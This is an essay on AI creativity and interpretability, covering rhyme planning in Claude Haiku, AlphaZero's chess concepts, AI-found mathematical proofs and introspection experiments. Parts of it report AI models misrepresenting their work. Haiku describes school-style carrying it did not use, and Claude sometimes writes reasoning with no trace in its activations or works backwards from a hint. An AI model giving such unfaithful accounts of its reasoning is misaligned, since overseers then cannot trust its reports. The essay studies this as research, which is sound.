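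Human ratings on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers had 720 people each rate ten answers from one model without knowing which came from the altered version. On the alternate uses task, the alteration raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43. When the models invented game-show challenges, originality rose by 0.40 but overall creativity by only 0.24.

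The unusual uses also became less useful, so they were not necessarily more creative. For example, hollowing out a book and turning it into a giant marimba scored well above average for originality but below average for utility. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in transformers they trained to connect concepts by unusual paths while obeying set constraints. The trade-off persisted as the models grew.

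The alteration also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by about 3 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by not altering weights that seemed important for such questions. This halved the number of altered weights, but accuracy fell slightly further. The same weights may serve both creativity and general knowledge, or the importance formula may be too crude to separate them. Either way, the researchers had not isolated a part of the model that handles only creativity.

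### Why more originality is not an explanation

These interventions change how often models give unusual answers, but they don't show how a model produces any particular answer. If a model usually suggests using a book as a planter, making that answer less likely makes rarer ideas more likely. Originality scores would then rise even if the process that produces the rare ideas had not changed. The drop in repeated words is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

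An originality direction may not apply beyond the test that produced it. Schapiro and colleagues also built a direction from the activations behind high-scoring and low-scoring lists of nouns. On that test, steering with the direction worked about as well as changing the weights, but it did not reliably improve human ratings of the models' unusual uses or game-show challenges. The direction probably partly represented how to do well at listing unrelated nouns.

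The rhyme swap explains more than strengthening the "Be weird" weights, which doesn't let someone predict a specific detail such as a marimba. The features altered in the swap have specific content, so someone who replaces "rabbit" with "green" can predict how the line will end.

### Why "rabbit", and whether the line is any good

Rhyme planning explains how a model can satisfy a constraint that applies to a whole line, which image generators that combine small patches often fail to do. It also explains how Haiku wrote one particular line, from the candidate words at the line break to the comparison that led up to "rabbit".

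"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" does not fully explain why Haiku ended the line with "rabbit" rather than "habit", since features for both words were active at the line break. The word "carrot" in the first line probably favored "rabbit". Researchers could test this by changing "carrot" to "cigarette" and measuring whether the "rabbit" features weaken and the "habit" features strengthen. They would still have to explain how training linked these words, and why features for these two candidates became active and not those for others.

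We also learn little about a line's quality from the plan. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" rhymes and is grammatical, but it awkwardly compares hunger to a hungry animal. A poet might notice this and look for a better line. In the rhyme experiments, researchers measured whether lines rhymed and whether their words led up to the ending. They did not look for anything inside the models that distinguishes a good line from one that merely fits. If researchers found such features, they could alter them and see whether the model then chose a worse line that still rhymed.

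## How AI systems came to new ideas in games and mathematics

People can often understand a new idea that an AI system produces, and sometimes use it themselves, but they know much less about how the system came to it. An expert may follow every step of a proof without learning why a model tried that approach. Games and mathematics are good places to study both the ideas and how systems reach them, because new ideas are easier to judge there than in poetry. Players can test whether a chess plan helps them win, and mathematicians can check a proof.

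### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which most experts would have thought gave away too much territory along the side. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won that game and the match. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe the move in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* as a prominent example of an idea that people at first found hard to grasp.

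Engineers designed the procedure AlphaGo used to choose its moves. One neural network, first trained on human games, suggested moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A search program used both to explore how the game might continue. The first network estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play move 37, but the search still selected it.

This explains how AlphaGo could choose a move that people would almost never play, but not why its networks rated the resulting positions so highly. Those ratings depended on patterns the networks had learned in training. Go players later worked out, by analysing the game rather than the networks, that the stone increased AlphaGo's influence over the centre of the board.

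### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues did look inside a network, that of AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They wanted to find chess concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and looked for these directions by comparing the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. If AlphaZero chose a line because it increased some concept, the activations should point further in that concept's direction at every step:

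*v* · (activations in the chosen line) ≥ *v* · (activations in the rejected line)

Here *v* is the concept's direction, a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero.

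They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training disagreed about the best move, which favoured concepts that the program had learned late. They then trained a much earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, tested it on new positions, and discarded the concepts it failed to learn. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they checked whether the direction for each remaining concept could be reconstructed better from the activations for 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games than from those for the same number in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

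Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the side of the board where they were already attacking, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which concepts usually matter in a position and so overlook others, while AlphaZero has no such expectations. Prior knowledge similarly leads people to assume that the four trees must stand on level ground.

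The experiment is evidence that people can pick up some of what a network has learned, but four players are a small sample. Some of their improvement may have come from practice, since training the student network on random positions improved it too, though much less.

The study explains less about how AlphaZero arrived at a plan. Strengthening the directions for concepts people already knew made AlphaZero's moves fit those concepts better, so the method can find directions that influence play. But a direction doesn't show how the network computes a concept from the positions of the pieces, or how it learned that concept from millions of games against itself.

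### A construction in many dimensions

The most thoroughly discussed mathematical case is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI announced in May 2026. The disproof's central idea is to use number fields of increasing degree. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify each number in it. The field behind Erdős's grid has degree 2, because each of its numbers has the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are fractions.

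To improve on the grid, OpenAI's model kept the size of the region fixed and increased the degree of the field. The obvious approach is to pick one richer field and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the proof, explains in Alon and colleagues' paper that this would have discouraged anyone who tried it, because whichever field they picked would only give back Erdős's own result, with no sign that a different field would help.

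Each number in these fields also marks a point in the plane. Adding a number of length 1 to a point gives another point exactly one unit away, so a field with many numbers of length 1 produces many pairs. For a field of degree 2*f*, the proof gives a set of at most *A*^*f* points with roughly *B*^*f* pairs or more, where *A* and *B* stay the same as *f* grows. It follows that

number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log *B* / log *A*)

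If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, for example, the exponent would be about 1.02 no matter how large *f* became, and any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture.

The hard part is keeping *B* larger than *A*, because fields usually become more complicated as their degree grows, which reduces the number of pairs. The model avoided this by using infinite class field towers, which are infinite sequences of larger and larger fields in which a measure of this complexity stays bounded. In the nine mathematicians' simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin raised this excess to 0.014, and he told Gizmodo (*An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*) that others had since reached about 0.03.

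Mathematicians now understand the idea well enough to use it elsewhere. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which held that for any set of numbers, either the set of their sums or the set of their products must be large.

### Where the idea came from

Most parts of the proof were already in the mathematical literature. Alon and colleagues trace crucial ideas to three earlier groups of mathematicians, and note that others had used class field towers to construct codes and pack spheres. Using numbers of high degree was natural in those problems because they involve many dimensions from the start, but it was less natural for points in a plane.

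People had also come close to the idea. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He writes that increasing the degree occurred to him, but that it is "a very scary dynamic" and often doesn't work. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did on the model's proof. She adds that without that proof, they would have had no particular reason to try.

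Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Arul Shankar, also one of the nine, concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". The two views are compatible if combining known tools can count as original, as Boden holds.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far such an idea lies from what experts already know. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct the proof. If the hints take *k* bits of information and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly

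2^*k* + *t*

The term is 2^*k* because someone without the hints could try every possible series of that length. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to try fields of increasing degree. Gowers thinks the series would be fairly short, though even the advice to look for a counterexample would have been valuable, because almost everyone believed the conjecture.

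Short hints would make the idea easier to find by persistent search, because there are only about a thousand possible series of 10 bits but more than a billion of 30. A system that knows a great deal of mathematics might therefore succeed by trying many approaches, while a person might reach the same idea by guessing well which one to try. Gowers's measure applies equally to both, so it can't be used to tell which process the model used.

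### What the published reasoning shows

The model's reasoning trace gives some evidence of how it reached the idea. Just before the sentence about number fields quoted earlier, the model wrote that the best arrangements of points can always be built from algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It then wrote that this degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Treating an apparent obstacle as a resource would look like a sign of representational change in a person's notes. It is weaker evidence in a model's trace, because the text need not match the model's internal computation.

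Shankar writes that the model spent most of the trace trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked quite methodically once it reached the crucial one. So the solution did not come from a single leap. Victor Wang thinks the trace likely shows that the model used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, one of the three groups. Wood complains that the model's finished paper does not properly cite such closely related work.

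However, OpenAI released only an abridged version of the trace, so readers can't count the approaches the model abandoned or check whether it had considered high degrees earlier. Some of the model's choices also remain unexplained. It used a type of class field tower based on the number 3, although one based on 2 is slightly simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues call the reason unclear and found only one line in the trace about possible "nuisances" with the simpler type.

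Mathematicians also know little about the failures. OpenAI says it tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but Sawin told Gizmodo that mathematicians don't know how many problems the model tried or how much computing power it used. A success is stronger evidence of the model's ability if it solves such problems often than if it solved one of several hundred. Wood points out that the published result also leaves out all the times AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

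### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late October 2026, models from two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central assumptions of theoretical computer science, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a formula. Each condition has a form such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

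Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes the algorithm in OpenAI's paper. Apart from a less important factor, its running time is at most

2^(*Cn* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

for some constant *C*. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually makes the exponent smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c*. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.66 when *n* is 2^100, and 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this general type cannot beat the best existing ones on 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The discovery therefore has no direct practical use, although it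 overturns a belief on which researchers had based hundreds of other results.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof, with a slightly weaker bound, for the proof-checking program Lean. The reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's revised paper to 25 October and Anthropic's, which names Claude as its author, to 26 October. The dates alone don't show whether the second system already knew that the hypothesis was false, which would have been a valuable hint in Gowers's sense. If it didn't, two systems reaching the same result so close together might suggest that the idea was within easy reach of current models.

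Computer scientists quickly began working with the result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a still simpler refutation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how to rescue many results that had depended on the hypothesis by using a weaker assumption that the new algorithms do not contradict. None of this work requires knowing how either model found its algorithm.

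### Making AI proofs easier to understand

Some AI proofs have been much harder to learn from. Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the papers OpenAI released in early October were difficult even for experts, and predicts that people will eventually write enlightening versions.

Gasarch could already explain one of them. The problem was to find the fewest colours needed to colour the whole plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians knew the answer was 5, 6 or 7. The lower limit of 5 came from a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured under this rule with four colours. When OpenAI's model ruled out 5, Gasarch assumed it had found a larger network. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) explains that the model instead used "measurable" colourings,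 in which the area of each colour is well defined. It proved that any five-colouring would lead to one with a weak form of this property, and that no such colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new.

People have simplified other proofs within weeks. In October OpenAI published a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to how mathematicians expect prime numbers to behave. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of Oxford reached an elegant version by discussing the problem with OpenAI's Astra model, and that Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, reduced the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers. Instead, he asks an AI system to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the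 details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck.

These efforts support a reply to the complaint that AI proofs give no insight. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that a hard-to-follow proof may have an easier equivalent, and proposes judging how easy a proof is partly by its length, leaving out standard concepts because readers already know them. A model may make a proof needlessly long by repeating an argument instead of defining a concept that covers every case. Barreto's version fits this proposal because his attempt to use more elementary tools also shortened the proof. But a short proof can still teach little. Bloom writes that the unit distance disproof showed how much number theory can contribute to geometry, but that some geometers may be disappointed because it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

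Simplifying a proof can also hide how the model found it. The original unit distance proof used many prime numbers and the type of tower based on 3. The nine mathematicians' version uses a single prime, which was Sawin's idea, and the type based on 2. This version makes the construction easier to understand, but it includes steps the model never took. Similarly, an AI system that explains a proof to Kerr is explaining why the theorem is true, not necessarily how another system discovered it.

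To explain the discovery itself, researchers would have to study what happened inside the model. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published study of the activations behind any of these mathematical results. The method that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero suggests one approach. A long reasoning trace also contains rejected lines of thought, so a company could compare the activations in those passages with those where the successful idea appears. This might reveal what the model represented differently, which the company could then test by intervention.

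### Poincaré's account of discovery

Mathematicians' accounts of discovery have similar gaps. The best known is by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described in *Science and Method* (1908) how he discovered a class of functions nearly 30 years earlier. He spent two weeks trying to prove that no such functions could exist. One evening he drank black coffee and could not sleep. Ideas seemed to collide until pairs locked together, and by morning he had shown that some of these functions exist. Like OpenAI's model, he succeeded by constructing something he might have kept trying to rule out.

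Later he left home to join a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it suddenly occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, although he had no time to check the idea until he returned home. He had not been thinking about the problem just before, and he could not say what had prompted the idea.

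Poincaré thought his mind had gone on combining ideas unconsciously, and that a sense of mathematical beauty selected only the most promising combinations to become conscious. This is a version of variation and selection, proposed half a century before Campbell's. But Poincaré could not observe this process, and he may not have remembered these events accurately after so many years.

One advantage of the model's trace is that the model wrote it while working on the problem. The trace also records many failed attempts of a kind that Poincaré thought usually stay unconscious. But the passage about enormous degrees does not explain why the model began to treat such degrees as useful at that point. Poincaré's account likewise does not explain why the connection with geometry came to him as he boarded the omnibus.

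## Whether brains and networks are equally opaque to their researchers

Researchers can observe everything that happens inside a large neural network but only a tiny part of what happens inside a living human brain. They don't understand either well enough to explain most creative acts. Asking the person or the model where an idea came from is not a reliable way to find out, because both can give false answers.

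A common argument holds that the two are equally opaque:

1. Nobody can say which steps inside a person's brain produced a particular creative act.
2. Nobody can say which steps inside a large AI model produced a particular creative act.
3. So brains and large models are opaque in the same way.

The first premise is true of Royen's proof and, as far as anyone knows, of every other human creative act. The second premise is true of the Erdős disproof. It is less true of short pieces of writing, because Lindsey and colleagues traced much of how the language model Haiku came to end a line with "rabbit".

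Even if both premises had no exceptions, the conclusion would not follow, because systems can be opaque in different ways. Researchers may be unable to observe what happens inside a system, to understand what they observe, or to predict what the system will do. A method that solves one of these problems may not solve the others.

### Observing and replaying

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare someone studying a neural network to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Neuroscientists have far less access to the human brain, even when they can place electrodes inside it.

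If researchers have full access to a model and can reproduce a run, they can return the model to the point just before an idea appeared, change one feature and let it continue. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when Haiku reached a line break, suppressing "rabbit" in one run and injecting "green" in another. Everything else stayed the same, so the change must have caused the difference in the next line.

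Nobody can do this with a person. Someone who has solved the four trees puzzle can't attempt it again as if it were new, so experimenters have to compare different people or different puzzles. Those comparisons introduce other differences. For example, the patients who did the alternate uses task during brain surgery always had the stimulation second, when they may have been more tired.

Only those who hold a model's weights can rerun it, and for the model behind the Erdős disproof, that is OpenAI. Other researchers may be able to observe as little of that model as they can of a stranger's brain. OpenAI could change this by sharing the model's files, but no similar decision would give researchers that kind of access to a brain.

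Even a complete record of a system's activity does not explain how the system works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose to explain what they saw. Researchers have to propose features because the numbers in a network aren't labeled with the features they represent. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with the microprocessor, where recordings of every transistor did not reveal how the chip carried out instructions.

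### Predicting

Researchers can predict a network's output exactly by running a copy of it with the same input and random choices. But, as with running the Game of Life, this doesn't give them a shorter way to reach the result.

Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know a new language model's hardware, calculations and training objective, yet cannot predict many of its abilities from its objective, training data and design. Engineers also cannot list in advance all the prompts that will trick a model into breaking its rules, so they have to find them by trial and error.

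Psychologists cannot run a copy of a person, but they know roughly what share of people will solve a familiar puzzle and which hints will help. They may therefore predict how people in general will do on that puzzle better than engineers can predict how an untested model will do on a new kind of problem. Neither group can predict the content of a truly new idea, for the reason Popper gave.

### Whether large models are too complex to explain

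In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone will ever explain a large model step by step. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind may have to fit into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far simpler.

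Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who made a similar point about programs that recognise pedestrians. He said that programmers would have found simple rules for this long ago if such rules worked. A short explanation might capture a model's main patterns but would leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. This is a particular problem for explaining creativity, because a new idea is likely to be an unusual case.

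They also give examples of explanations that failed. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, a team spent months finding the parts involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format.

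If this objection is right, it also applies to brains, which supports the view that brains and networks are equally hard to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that psychologists rarely try to explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They recommend studying patterns across many units and altering those patterns to control a model. The "confidence direction" that makes reasoning models stop or reconsider is one such pattern. It gives researchers some control but doesn't explain how a model finds a better idea.

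However, researchers can explain a single act briefly, even though no paragraph could describe everything Haiku can do. Haiku reached "Austin" mainly because "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals. This explanation omits most of what happened in the network, but the switch to "Sacramento" is good evidence that it includes a step that affected the answer.

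It is harder to tell whether a few steps in a creative act matter much more than the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who picks one parking space over the one next to it. The driver may choose it because a tree shades it, but often the choice comes from countless small influences, none of which stands out. If a model turned to number fields because of many such influences, any short explanation would be false. Nobody has yet examined the activations to find out.

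Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful, though they agree that understanding involves compression. An equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions, but a list of random numbers can't be shortened much. A network that does well on new examples must have found regularities in its training data, and an explanation can use them. The network that learned modular addition fits this view, because a few lines of trigonometry describe what it does. But recognising pedestrians may not have a short, exact solution as modular addition does.

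Compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to follow. A network might also rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but can't be grasped by any person. They call the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant "Explanatory Optimism", and offer it as a conjecture without arguing for it.

Chess grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero, which shows that people can pick up some of a network's unfamiliar concepts. But the researchers had already discarded every concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero failed to learn, and these may have included some that people could never learn. The grandmasters' success therefore does not show that such concepts are rare.

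### Amodei's forecast

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, an "MRI for AI". Anthropic aimed for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Its researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

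The 2027 goal looks doubtful, and it is too early to judge the longer forecast, which ends between 2030 and 2035. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how models do it. They warned that the gap could widen as models grow, partly because they reason in ways that researchers cannot yet trace.

Reaching either target would not necessarily explain a creative idea. A scan could reveal that a model tends to deceive people and still not show how it found a proof. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point about the comparison with MRI, which can link brain areas to tasks but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

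### The two-cord problem

An experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier (1931) suggests that the person who had an idea may not be the best authority on where it came from. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, one near a wall and the other in the middle of the room, and asked 61 people to tie the ends together. Nobody could reach one cord while holding the other. People could use anything in the room, and each time they found a solution, Maier asked for another.

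Some people lengthened one cord, and some pulled it in with a pole. Maier was most interested in a solution that required them to see the cord differently, which was to tie a weight to the middle cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. If people had not found this solution after at least ten minutes and were ready to give up, he walked past the middle cord and set it swinging.

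According to PsyBlog's *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso*, only about a third of Maier's participants realised afterwards that he had given them a hint. Most gave other accounts of how they had reached the solution, some quite inventive. Maier also tried twirling a weight on a cord as another hint, but it didn't help anyone.

The experiment shows that a hint can lead people to an insight without their realizing that the hint helped. It is weaker evidence about any one person, because someone who did not mention the hint might have been about to find the solution anyway.

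*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher thought processes. People were sometimes unaware of what had influenced them, of how they had responded, or of the link between the two. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

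Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalysed one of the experiments and found that people did have some access to their own thinking. They suggested asking when people can report accurately, rather than whether they can. Timing is probably part of the answer, since later research found that people forgot and invented a lot when they gave their reports after finishing a task. This is another reason to be cautious about Poincaré's memories.

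False explanations can also be hard to recognise. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose between two options, such as photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps their choice for the one they rejected. Many people miss the swap and explain why they chose the option they had rejected. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) compared the wording of these explanations with the wording of the reasons people gave for their real choices, and found very few differences.

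### How Claude explained its arithmetic

Haiku gave a false explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Its attribution graph showed two main routes working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they led to 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

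Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating the many human explanations in its training data, but had to develop its own method of getting the right answer in a single step. Like the explanations Nisbett and Wilson describe people giving, Haiku's is plausible in general but does not come from observing what happened.

A model's account of its own reasoning is sometimes accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched its activations, which included features for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When the question included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes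 worked backwards from the hint.

People and models differ here because researchers can compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. Maier could tell that people had overlooked a cause only because he had set the cord swinging himself, and without that hint he could not have checked their explanations. Lindsey and colleagues did not need to plant a cause, because they could look inside Haiku and find that it had not carried the 1.

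### Whether models can report their own states

Other experiments test whether a model can report something about its activations that it could not learn from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then asked whether they detected one. To inject "dust", for example, he steered the model with the difference between its activations for "Tell me about dust" and its average for other words.

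With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text.

Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the model's activations from before that reply, it tended to say the word was intentional. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, and altering that state could make it claim an intention it never had.

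Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models are better at noticing an injected concept than at identifying it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9% correctly. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, with a real signal that something is unusual followed by an invented explanation of what it is.

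The signal may not be specific to the model's internal state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed able to detect injections often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models could choose between an altered prompt, an injection and no change, they could not reliably tell altered prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may just be detecting that something is odd.

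*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that injections can also make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such effect when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions, but the results for open models are less clear. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's settings, Qwen3-235B claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes cannot explain the whole result.

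*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how the open model Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. By default, a group of "gate" features leads the model to answer no when asked whether it detects one. An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer yes. Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which helps explain why a model can notice an injection without identifying it.

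The same study found that removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single vector and adding it to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms. Researchers may therefore be able to train models to report some of their internal states more accurately, and can check the reports against the activations.

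In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the concept. They have no such answer for the Erdős disproof, since nobody has traced how the model came to consider number fields. A rhyme would be an easier test. Researchers could ask Haiku why it ended a line with "rabbit", change the features that led to that word, and see whether its explanation changed.
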